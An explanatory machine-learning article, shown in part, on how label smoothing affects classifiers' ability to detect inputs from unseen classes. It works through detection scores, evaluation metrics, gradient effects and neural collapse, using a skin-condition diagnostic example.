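# Soft labels and label smoothing in classifiers that must detect unseen classes

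## What novel-class detection asks of a classifier

Novel-class detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained classifier belongs to a class in the training data (a known class) or to a class that the training data lacked (an unseen class). Researchers study it under two names. In open-set recognition, the system must classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unseen ones. In out-of-distribution detection, the system only has to reject, and the task often covers other kinds of unfamiliar input.

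*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool trained to distinguish five skin conditions. If a patient has a sixth, any diagnosis the tool returns will be wrong, because its only outputs are the five it learned. *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (Rabin, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that a network has to pick from its known labels, which works only while every input belongs to one of them. The classifier needs a further answer, "none of these", and a rule for when to give it. The usual rule is to compute a score for each input and flag the input as belonging to an unseen class when the score falls below a threshold.

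### How the sixth condition gets a confident diagnosis

A neural classifier has two parts. The encoder turns the photograph into a vector of numbers, the features. The last layer, or head, turns the features into one number per class, and these numbers are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the photograph of the sixth condition produces the logits 4, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 1.65, 1, 0.61 and 0.37, which sum to 58.2, so the first condition receives 54.6/58.2, or 94%. This can happen whenever the photograph looks more like the first condition than the other four, even if it doesn't look much like the first. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all five would still give 94%.

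Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them become large differences between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

Training widens the differences. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, compares the probabilities p with a target distribution q:

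loss = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

With a hard label, q puts probability 1 on the labelled class and 0 on the rest, so the loss reduces to −log p for the labelled class. Its gradient with respect to each logit is p_k − q_k. As long as the labelled class has a probability below 1, each training step raises its logit and lowers the others. No finite set of logits brings softmax to exactly 1, so these updates get smaller but never stop. The training photographs show only the five known conditions, so the loss does not directly constrain what the network does with a photograph of a sixth.

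### Hard labels, soft labels and label smoothing

A soft label is a target that spreads probability over several classes. If three of four dermatologists diagnosed eczema and the fourth psoriasis, a target of 0.75 and 0.25 would record the disagreement. Class hierarchies and the outputs of another network can supply soft labels too. Label smoothing is the plainest version, since it draws on no information about the example beyond its hard label:

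smoothed target = (1 − ε) × one-hot + ε/C on each of the C classes

Label smoothing takes a share ε of the target, called the smoothing strength, from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all classes, including the labelled one. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the labelled class has a target of 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, and the other nine have 0.01 each.

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) and explained it in two ways. In the first, the true label is replaced, with probability ε, by a class drawn at random, and the smoothed target is the distribution of the resulting label. The second splits the loss into (1 − ε) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus ε times the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output. The second term grows when any class gets a probability near zero, so it penalises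 very confident outputs, and the best logits for a training example are now a finite distance apart. The paper's stated aims were to curb overfitting and keep the network adaptable during training, and they did not include detecting unseen classes.

Label smoothing improved accuracy slightly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, setting ε = 0.1 lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, also list improvements in machine translation and speech recognition. In their own image classifiers, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on one dataset and showed no change beyond noise on two others.

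Müller and colleagues found a larger effect on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error was 0.150 with hard labels and 0.024 with smoothing at ε = 0.05. On ImageNet, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduced the error from 0.071 to 0.035. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits of a finished network by a constant, did slightly better in both cases (0.021 and 0.022). Smoothing adds little computation, though, and has stayed in use. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) applies it to language models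 whose calibration had worsened during fine-tuning.

Label smoothing thus became routine for what it does on known classes. None of these accuracy or calibration figures involves a single unseen input.

### Four detection scores

Most detectors compute a score from numbers the trained classifier already produces, without changing the classifier. By convention, a high score means "familiar". Below are three common scores for the photograph above and for a second input whose logits are each 5 larger than the photograph's.

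| Score | Reads | Logits 4, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 | Logits 9, 5.5, 5, 4.5, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | logits, after softmax | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Maximum logit score (MLS) | logits | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| Negative energy | logits | 4.06 | 9.06 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP, the highest class probability, as a baseline. They noted that it is a poor measure of confidence in absolute terms but can still rank inputs usefully, because unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower values than familiar ones.

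The maximum logit score (MLS) skips softmax and takes the highest logit. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) supports this choice by arguing that unseen inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors, and therefore smaller logits, and that softmax removes much of this information. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) reports that the average feature length in a small digit classifier was 94.9 for known inputs and 32.3 for unseen ones.

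The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), combines all the logits. In its simplest form, the negative energy is log Σ_k exp(z_k), a smooth approximation to the largest logit. In one example, it separates two images better than MSP does, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. For an image from a known class and a photograph of a house number, MSP was 1.0 and 0.99, while negative energy was 11.19 and 7.11. The logarithm of MSP equals MLS minus the negative energy. In the table, 4.00 − 4.06 is −0.06, and exp(−0.06) is 0.94. MLS and negative energy both tend to be higher for known inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal. Raw logits also have a drawback, because some classes get systematically larger logits than others whatever the input,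 as *TriScore* (2026) notes. The energy score mixes this offset with the evidence about the particular image.

The table has no column for the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) because KNN uses the features instead of the logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) run every training image through the encoder, scale each feature vector to length 1 and store it. They encode and scale each new input the same way, then use its distance to the k-th closest stored vector as the score (k was 50 for CIFAR-10). A large distance marks the input as unseen. Scaling removes the length of the features, which MLS and energy use, so KNN depends only on their direction.

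How well that works depends on the encoder. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, Sun and colleagues report an average AUROC (a measure of ranking, explained below) of 94.6% for KNN and 90.9% for MSP. KNN's average rose to 97.9% when they trained the encoder with a loss that pulls together the features of images from the same class.

Setting the threshold requires no examples from unseen classes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set it for KNN by computing the k-th-neighbour distance for every item in a reference set of known data, then placing the threshold so that a chosen small share of those items lies beyond it.

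### Measuring a detector

Suppose the skin tool sees five photographs of known conditions and three of unseen ones, with these MSP values:

- known: 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60
- unseen: 0.94, 0.70, 0.50

AUROC is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The five known and three unseen photographs form 15 pairs. The known photographs at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all three unseen ones, those at 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than two, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than only the unseen one at 0.50. The known photograph therefore scores higher in 11 of the 15 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 73%.

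The false-positive rate at 95% (FPR95) is the share of unseen inputs that pass at a single threshold, the one that lets through 95% of known inputs. Lower is better. With only five known photographs, all five must pass to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the three unseen photographs also pass, so FPR95 is 67%.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank two detection scores differently because FPR95 uses a single threshold, while AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of house numbers, replacing MSP with energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

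Neither measure accounts for whether the known photographs were diagnosed correctly, and *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticizes AUROC for this omission. The open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, does account for it. For each threshold, it pairs the share of known inputs that pass and are classified correctly with the share of unseen inputs that pass. Suppose the tool misdiagnosed the known photograph at 0.90. At a threshold of 0.95, it correctly diagnoses two of the five known photographs (40%) and lets no unseen one through. At 0.60, it correctly diagnoses four of five (80%), which is also its ordinary accuracy, but it also gives a diagnosis for two of the three unseen photographs. The share of unseen inputs that pass is the false-positive rate. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) compares methods at a fixed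 false-positive rate because, in a clinic, a high rate means that unknown diseases are often mistaken for known ones.

The share of known inputs classified correctly depends heavily on the chosen false-positive rate. When Dhamija and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on unseen classes from CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 51% of known inputs at a false-positive rate of 10%, 23% at 1%, and 7% at 0.1%. Many papers summarize the OSCR curve by the area under it. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that this is sometimes impossible, because if many inputs have a probability that rounds to exactly 1, no threshold separates them and the curve has no left-hand end.

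### Three tasks that resemble it

Calibration is the easiest property to confuse with novel-class detection, since both involve confidence. A classifier that is right on 90% of known inputs and returns a confidence of 0.9 for every input, seen or unseen, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting unseen classes is 50%. Vaze and colleagues argue that a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated, so its low-confidence predictions should be a better sign of a new class. Across small benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC. But calibration is a weak explanation for this correlation, because it is defined only for known classes and guarantees nothing about unseen ones.

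In selective classification, the system withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong on inputs from known classes. For example, it may refer a blurred photograph of eczema to a doctor even though eczema is a known class. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured maximum softmax probability (MSP) on both this task and novel-class detection. For their digit classifier, MSP reached an AUROC of 97% at detecting misclassified digits and 85% at detecting letters in printed typefaces. For CIFAR-10, it did better on photographs of unfamiliar scenes (95%) than on errors (93%). A change in training can also help one task and harm the other.

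A new camera or different lighting can also change how the photographs look, but the right answer is still one of the five conditions. This is usually called covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes is called semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) illustrates covariate shift with a dog wearing a raincoat, which is still a dog, and semantic shift with a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats.

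Test sets often mix the two. Vaze and colleagues criticise a standard benchmark in which a classifier of aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks has to reject bees and porcupines. A classifier may succeed there by using differences in colour and texture rather than the features that make a class new. The researchers propose finer categories, such as bird species, and grade each unseen species by how many visible traits it shares with the known ones. MLS reached an AUROC of 88.3% on the easier bird species, which are far from the known classes, and 79.3% on the harder ones, which are near. The skin tool faces the near kind, since a sixth rash looks much like the other five.

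### The question for soft labels

Halving all eight scores in the worked example makes the tool's predictions look far less confident, and the old threshold of 0.6 would now reject every photograph. AUROC is still 11/15, because each pair keeps its order, and FPR95 and OSCR do not change either once the threshold is adjusted. Dhamija and colleagues require that any sound measure stay the same when scores are rescaled without changing their order.

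Label smoothing trains a classifier to be less confident, so lower scores after smoothing are not evidence of a better detector. Smoothing also changes the gradients throughout training, rather than just rescaling the finished scores. This changes the weights of the encoder and the head, so the network may rank inputs differently than it would without smoothing. Published results conflict on whether softer targets make known and unseen inputs easier to tell apart or only make every prediction less confident, and the effect can differ between scores computed from the logits and scores computed from the features.

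## How smoothing changes the scores

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the maximum logit score (MLS) and the energy score are all computed from the logits. For inputs from known classes, simple algebra shows how label smoothing shifts the logits. The training loss sets no target for inputs from unseen classes, so the effect on their logits has to be measured.

### A finite target for the logits

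With a hard label, the loss approaches its lowest value only as the gap between the true class's logit and the others goes to infinity. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) contrasts this with logit penalties that give each example a finite optimum.

Label smoothing makes the optimum finite too, because softmax can match the smoothed target of 1 − ε + ε/C for the true class and ε/C for each of the others. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the best gap is

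optimal gap = ln((1 − ε + ε/C) / (ε/C))

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the ratio is 0.91/0.01 = 91 and the gap is ln 91 = 4.51. With 1,000 classes, the ratio is 9,001 and the gap is 9.11. The skin tool, with its five conditions, would have a gap of 3.83.

| Classes (C) | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.56 | 3.83 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 6.80 | 5.99 |
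| 1,000 | 9.85 | 9.11 | 8.29 |

Doubling ε reduces the gap by only 0.7 or 0.8, while going from ten classes to 1,000 increases it by more than 4.5. The target probability hardly changes with the number of classes (0.91 for ten, 0.9001 for 1,000), but reaching it requires a larger gap because the correct class must outweigh more wrong ones.

Real networks come close to this value. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared two ImageNet classifiers of the same design, one trained with smoothing and one without, and measured the gap between the highest logit and the average of the rest. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value and had fewer extremes. (That paper's formula, ln((C − 1)(1 − ε)/ε), spreads ε over the wrong classes only. It gives 4.39 for ten classes and still about 9.1 for 1,000.)

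The formula determines the gap between the logits but not their overall level. That level affects MLS but not softmax. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that the optimal logits under smoothing are finite, but the proof must assume that one of them is finite.

In practice the average logit stays close to zero, where it started. The cross-entropy gradients on the logits, p_k − q_k, sum to zero over the classes, so a plain gradient step doesn't change the sum of the head's weights across classes. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, report an average logit of about 0.003 for an ImageNet classifier trained with ε = 0.2. If the average is zero, the optimal true logit is the gap between it and the other logits times (C − 1)/C. With ε = 0.1, this is 4.06 for ten classes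 and 9.10 for 1,000. Smoothing therefore limits MLS as well as MSP on well-learned examples.

### Lower confidence, same ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a lower limit on confidence doesn't change it by itself. Suppose a network could fit its targets perfectly, including for ambiguous photographs where more than one diagnosis is plausible. If hard labels led to an MSP of m on some photograph, smoothed labels would lead to

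(1 − ε)m + ε/C

The smoothed score rises linearly with the original score, so the order of the scores stays the same. For the skin tool at ε = 0.1, scores of 0.99, 0.94 and 0.70 would become 0.911, 0.866 and 0.65.

Xia and colleagues make this point about ranking correct and incorrect predictions, and add that it holds only where the network fits the data well. No network fits its data equally well everywhere, and unseen classes are an extreme case because the network has never fitted them.

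The classifier can also output a probability above the 0.92 target. If a training example's probability rises above 0.92, the gradient changes sign and pulls it back down. A photograph of a sixth condition, absent from the training data, gets no such correction, and softmax can still give it a score of 0.97.

Smoothing has the minor benefit of preventing most ties caused by rounding. In a ten-class network, single-precision arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1 when the top logit exceeds the others by 20 or more, and smoothing keeps most gaps well below that. Higher precision solves the same problem without retraining. Xia and colleagues computed their scores in double precision to limit such errors.

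### An uneven push on the top logit

Smoothing changes the gradient on each logit by the difference between the hard label and the smoothed one:

- on the true class, it adds ε(1 − 1/C)
- on every other class, it adds −ε/C

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the positive amount holds the true logit down and the negative amounts push the others up slightly. For the skin tool at ε = 0.1, smoothing changes the gradient by +0.08 for the true condition and −0.02 for each of the other four, and these changes sum to zero. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) derives the same gradient in a study of attacks on the privacy of training data.

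The added amount depends only on the label. The top logit belongs to whichever class the network predicts, so the effect of smoothing on it depends on whether the prediction is right. For example, a training photograph with the logits used earlier (4, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1) has a probability of 0.938 for the first condition. The gradients on its top logit for two possible labels are shown below.

| Labelled condition | Hard label | Smoothed label | Change |
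|---|---|---|---|
| First (prediction right) | −0.062 | +0.018 | +0.08 |
| Second (prediction wrong) | +0.938 | +0.918 | −0.02 |

When the prediction is right, a hard label still pushes the top logit up, while the smoothed label pushes it down because the predicted probability of 0.938 is already above the target of 0.92. When the prediction is wrong, both labels push the top logit down strongly, the smoothed label slightly less so.

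Xia and colleagues use this difference to explain why smoothing harms selective classification. They write P_error for the probability that the predicted class is wrong for a given input. Averaged over the labels that the input might have, the change in the gradient on the top logit is

ε(1 − P_error) − ε/C

Suppose the skin tool assigns the same confidence to its diagnoses of two photographs, but one diagnosis has a 5% chance of being wrong and the other has a 40% chance. At ε = 0.1, the added gradient is 0.075 on the reliable diagnosis and 0.04 on the unreliable one, so smoothing lowers confidence almost twice as strongly on the reliable one. If this continues through training, reliable predictions lose confidence relative to unreliable ones, and the ranking gets worse. The added gradient is proportional to ε, so stronger smoothing should do more harm.

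To test the account, Xia and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions that had the same MSP, using images outside the training set. In an ImageNet classifier trained with smoothing, the wrong predictions had higher top logits than the right ones. With hard labels, the two groups had similar top logits. The pattern also appeared in a small CIFAR-100 classifier and, less obviously, in a transformer and a network that labels each pixel of street scenes. If two inputs have the same MSP and one has a higher top logit, its other logits must be higher too. MLS uses only the top logit, so it would rank that input as more familiar.

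The imbalance arises only if the network misclassifies some training examples. Once it classifies them all correctly, smoothing adds the same amount, ε(1 − 1/C), to every top logit. Xia and colleagues conjecture that this is why smoothing had a weaker effect in their small experiments on tabular data about bank customers and online shoppers, which were easier to fit. They also note that those experiments contained too few errors for precise estimates.

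The formula describes a gradient during training, and the network never trains on unseen inputs, so the formula does not directly apply to unseen classes. If it did, P_error would be 1, because every prediction for an unseen input is wrong, and the formula would give −ε/C. Smoothing would then lower the top logits of known inputs and leave those of unseen inputs alone. Xia and colleagues did not test whether their analysis extends to unseen classes, and they name the effect of smoothing on out-of-distribution detection as a direction for future work.

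### A proof that needs the right prediction

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) examines why newer versions of some widely used image classifiers are more accurate than the older versions but worse at detecting unseen classes. Its explanation rests on two propositions, one about how smoothing affects the top logit and one about how that effect changes AUROC.

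According to Proposition 4.1, a single step of gradient descent raises the top logit by no more with smoothing than with hard labels, because the gradient that smoothing adds for that logit is never negative. The proposition does not specify whether the top logit belongs to the true class.

The proposition in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* holds only for training examples that the network classifies correctly. The proof in the supplement correctly shows that smoothing changes each gradient by the hard label minus the smoothed one, but then sets the change at the top logit to ε(1 − 1/C), which is the value for the true class. If the network predicts the wrong class, the correct value is −ε/C and the inequality fails, as in the second row of the table above.

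A weaker version survives. If the network classifies a share A of its training examples correctly, the average change in the gradient on the top logit is

ε(A − 1/C)

This is positive whenever A is above 1/C, the accuracy of random guessing. With 200 classes and ε = 0.1, the change is +0.0995 for a right prediction and −0.0005 for a wrong one, so smoothing lowers the top logits of any reasonably accurate network on average, which is enough to support the paper's broader point.

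A second gap is that all the classes share the encoder, so a change to its weights that lowers one logit also moves the others. The proof leaves out these side effects on the grounds that the gradient on the top logit is much larger than the gradients on the rest. This cannot be true for a wrong prediction with a hard label. The gradient on the top logit is the probability of the predicted class, and the gradient on the true logit has size 1 minus the probability of the true class. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so the gradient on the true logit is at least as large as the gradient on the top logit. In the example above, the sizes are 0.938 for the top logit and 0.972 for the true one.

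Even for correct predictions, the argument applies only to a single training step on one example, starting from the same weights. By the end of training, two networks have gone through many thousands of steps, and their weights have long since diverged.

### When known inputs lose a larger share

Lowering the top logits does not necessarily harm detection. Xiong and colleagues point out that subtracting the same constant from every logit leaves performance unchanged. Let r_known and r_unseen be the shares of their top logit that known and unseen inputs lose. By Proposition 4.2, if the top logits of known inputs are not negative and r_unseen < r_known < 1, the AUROC of MLS cannot rise. Any fall stays the same or grows as (r_known − r_unseen)/(1 − r_unseen) increases.

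Three known and three unseen inputs are enough to show the effect.

| Cut | Known | Unseen | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 10, 8 | 9, 7, 5 | 8/9 |
| 30% from both groups | 8.4, 7.0, 5.6 | 6.3, 4.9, 3.5 | 8/9 |
| 30% from known, 10% from unseen | 8.4, 7.0, 5.6 | 8.1, 6.3, 4.5 | 6/9 |

Before any cut, the known input scores higher in all nine pairs except 8 against 9. Cutting both groups' scores by 30% leaves the order in every pair unchanged. With the unequal cut, a known input stays ahead only if the unseen score was originally below 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, of the known one. The known input therefore loses its lead in 10 against 9 and 8 against 7, but keeps it in 12 against 9, because 9 is only 75% of 12.

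Only pairs with close scores flip. Near unseen classes tend to produce more of these pairs than far unseen classes do, so the same two shares would probably lower AUROC more on near classes. The proposition does not establish whether the shares would be the same for near and far classes.

Xiong and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, that differed only in whether they used label smoothing at ε = 0.1. Smoothing lowered the top logits for inputs from both known and unseen classes, but by a larger percentage for known ones. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, produced the same pattern. Blanking out random patches or applying random transformations, which alter the images but not the labels, hardly changed the top logits. Smoothing also made MLS worse at ranking known inputs above unseen ones, lowering its average AUROC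 from 87.0% to 84.0%.

The bars fit the explanation but cannot establish it alone, because they show only a difference between averages and the proof needs a much stronger condition. Proposition 4.2 assumes that every known input loses one fixed share and every unseen input another. The supplement extends the result to shares that vary between inputs, but only if every known input loses a larger share than any unseen input.

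To see why, replace each score s in the example with 2 + s/2. The known scores become 8, 7 and 6, and the unseen ones 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5. Known inputs lose 29% on average and unseen inputs 20%, yet the AUROC is still 8/9 because the rule keeps the scores in the same order. Any rule that compresses high scores more than low ones will produce this pattern, since known inputs tend to have higher top logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also observes this tendency. Limiting the logit gap compresses scores in this way. Some of the difference between the bars could therefore arise without any harm to detection, but the measured fall in AUROC is evidence that the order changed too.

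Proposition 4.2 concerns MLS, but the energy score should behave similarly because the largest logit dominates it. At the ten-class optimum with ε = 0.1, the negative energy is only 0.09 above the top logit. Results for MLS do not necessarily hold for MSP, which depends on the gaps between logits and can rank inputs differently even when every logit shrinks by the same factor. For example, an input with logits 5, 4, 0, 0, 0 has an MSP of 0.72, below the 0.75 of an input with logits 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0. Halving all the logits changes these values to 0.54 and 0.47, which reverses the order. MLS ranks the first input higher in both cases.

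### What happens to unseen inputs

Smoothing changes the logits of an unseen input only through the weights that all inputs share, and the loss does not determine how large that change is.

Smoothing would not harm MLS if it only shrank the head's weight vectors by a common factor. Each logit is the dot product of the features and one of those vectors, plus a constant that is usually small, so every input would lose almost the same share of its top logit, whether its class was known or not. The second row of the table of cuts shows this case, with AUROC unchanged at 8/9. To cause a real change in ranking, smoothing must alter the directions of the weight vectors or the features themselves.

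*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* models the features of an unseen input as a blend of features from two known classes, plus noise. Suppose that a ten-class network trained with hard labels gives a typical known input a logit of 12 for its true class and 0 for the others. Ignoring the noise, an unseen input halfway between two classes has a logit of 6 for each. If smoothing reduces the known input's logit to 4.51, the unseen input's logits fall to about 2.26. Both inputs' top logits fall by 62%, so MLS still ranks the known input higher. The ranking can change only if the encoder no longer places the unseen input halfway between the two classes, or if smoothing shrinks the logits of some classes more than others.

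Someone building a detector can measure the shares by training two networks that differ only in ε and running the same known and unseen test images through both. AUROC is just as easy to compute from those images and measures detection directly. The shares help explain a change in AUROC, but they cannot predict one for unseen classes whose images nobody has collected. Shrinking the whole head by a common factor would not change the MLS ranking, so much of the explanation must come from how smoothing changes the features.

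## How smoothing changes the features

Label smoothing sets a target for the logits. The head computes the logits from the features, so this target also constrains where the features can lie.

### Tight clusters at equal distances

Müller and colleagues call the head's weight vector for a class its template. If x is the feature vector and w_k is the template of class k, then

‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

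The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the templates usually have similar lengths, so a higher logit x·w_k means a shorter distance to the template. The gap between two logits is half the difference between the two squared distances. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the optimal gap is 4.51, so the squared distance to every wrong template should be 9.02 larger than the squared distance to the right one.

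Label smoothing favours features that put the correct class's logit above every wrong class's logit by the same amount, however much the image resembles any of the wrong classes. If a photograph of eczema looks a little like psoriasis, the smoothed loss favours features that are no closer to the psoriasis template than to the templates of the other wrong classes. A hard label only pushes the eczema logit above the rest, so the photograph's features can stay closer to the psoriasis template than to the others.

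Müller and colleagues trained image classifiers with hard labels and with label smoothing (ε = 0.1). They projected the features of images from three classes at a time onto the plane through the three classes' templates. The aeroplanes, cars and birds of CIFAR-10 formed broad clusters with hard labels, but with smoothing the training images formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet showed the same pattern.

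One ImageNet example used two similar breeds, the toy poodle and the miniature poodle, and a fish, the tench. With hard labels, the two poodle clusters lay side by side, and the images varied continuously along the way from poodles to tench. With smoothing, the poodles formed an arc, because every poodle now had to be equally far from the tench template. The features no longer recorded how much a particular poodle looked like a tench. (Student networks learn from similarities of this kind, and smoothing made the teachers in the same paper less useful to them.)

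Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information was lost. For 600 training images, half aeroplanes and half dogs, they measured how much information the difference between the aeroplane and dog logits gave about which image the network had received. The measure would be ln 600, or 6.4, if the difference identified every image, and ln 2, or 0.69, if it identified only the class. The measure rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing, to slightly above ln 2.

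These results are limited in two ways as evidence about novel-class detection. First, the projection shows only the plane through three templates, and the information estimate uses a single difference between logits. A feature vector often has hundreds of entries and can vary in directions that affect no logit. Second, the tight clusters consist of training images. In the CIFAR-100 network, one class formed a very tight cluster in training, but its validation images spread out towards the centre of the triangle. Images from unseen classes differ from the training data even more than validation images do.

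### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that networks approach when training continues long after they classify almost every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, study three of its properties:

- **NC1:** the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
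- **NC2:** the class means, measured from the mean of all the features, converge to the corners of a regular simplex.
- **NC3:** the head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.

A regular simplex is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The class means all have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). For the skin tool's five conditions, the cosine is −0.25, an angle of about 104°. For 1,000 classes, it is −0.001, almost a right angle. This arrangement makes the smallest angle between any two class means as large as possible.

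The simplex needs at least C − 1 feature dimensions. Image classifiers usually have enough, but Müller and colleagues' translation model had about 30,000 possible tokens and 512 dimensions. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Kobzar, 2026) shows that features still collapse when there are too few dimensions for a simplex, but into other geometric figures.

Guo and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, for 800 passes through the data, with hard labels and with ε = 0.05. They measured the first property as

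NC1 = (1/C) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. A value of zero means that the classes have no spread in the directions that separate them. With smoothing, NC1 fell faster and ended lower, and the class means also came closer to a simplex. Even when the two networks had the same NC1 during training, the smoothed network's class means were closer to a simplex. Guo and colleagues attribute this to smoothing giving every wrong class the same target.

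The simplex itself is the same for both kinds of label. Guo and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that treats the features as free variables and penalises large features and large head weights, which imitates weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training). In the solution, smoothing and the penalties appear only as the sum

ε + √(CN) · λ

where N is the number of training examples and λ is the geometric mean of the two penalty coefficients. Substituting this sum for ε in the formula for the optimal gap gives the gap in this model. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, λ = 0.00014 has the same effect as ε = 0.1.

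Real weight decay penalises the encoder's weights rather than the features, so these numbers do not transfer directly. But the model suggests that weight decay has part of the same effect as smoothing, because it also gives hard labels a finite optimum with the same geometry. Adding smoothing could therefore have a larger effect on a network trained without weight decay than on one trained with it.

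Squared-error loss leads to a similar conclusion. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, show that the head's bias compensates for the average of the labels, whatever the encoding. With balanced classes, subtracting this average from a smoothed label gives (1 − ε) times the result for a hard label, so uniform smoothing changes the scale of the targets but not their arrangement.

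If hard and smoothed labels have the same ideal geometry, the differences between real networks must come largely from how closely each network approaches it. Guo and colleagues used weight decay in every run, so their results show that adding smoothing brings a network closer to that geometry than weight decay alone does. Collapse stayed strong for ε from 0.02 to 0.8 and weakened outside that range. They did not test unseen classes.

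Their NC1 measure also ignores spread in directions that do not separate the class means, whereas a nearest-neighbour score (KNN) uses every direction. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared whole feature vectors in ImageNet classifiers, again with weight decay in every network. On validation images, smoothing reduced the average distance within a class by 23%, from 0.331 to 0.254. An index of class separation, which compares distances within classes with distances overall, rose only from 0.445 to 0.461. Most of the contraction therefore brought images of different classes closer together too.

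### Two predictions for an unseen class

Suppose that, with hard labels, photographs of the five known skin conditions lie up to 4 units from the nearest class mean and photographs of a sixth, unseen condition lie 3 to 6 units away, so the two groups overlap. If smoothing pulls the known photographs to within 2 units and leaves the sixth condition's photographs where they were, a threshold of 2.5 separates the groups perfectly. On this view, tight clusters help because they leave more empty space where an unseen class can lie without overlapping the known ones.

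The lost information could instead make unseen classes harder to detect. Suppose the sixth condition looks like eczema except for a faint ring around each patch. Only some eczema photographs show a similar ring, so training that draws all eczema photographs together encourages the encoder to ignore it. The sixth condition then falls inside the eczema cluster, and no score computed from the features or logits can separate the two. Near unseen classes should be more at risk than far ones because they share more traits with a known class.

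Neural collapse is compatible with both outcomes because it describes only the training examples, while detection also depends on where the encoder maps unseen inputs. If the encoder mapped every photograph, known or unseen, to one of five points, every distance to the nearest training example would be zero and AUROC would be 50%. If it mapped only the known photographs to those points, AUROC would be 100%.

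Some measurements support the first prediction. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) builds a detector on the observation that known inputs form clusters and unseen ones deviate from them. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of one network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse detected unseen data better, with a correlation of 0.77 across layers and four unseen datasets. The layers also differ in depth, so collapse may not be the only reason.

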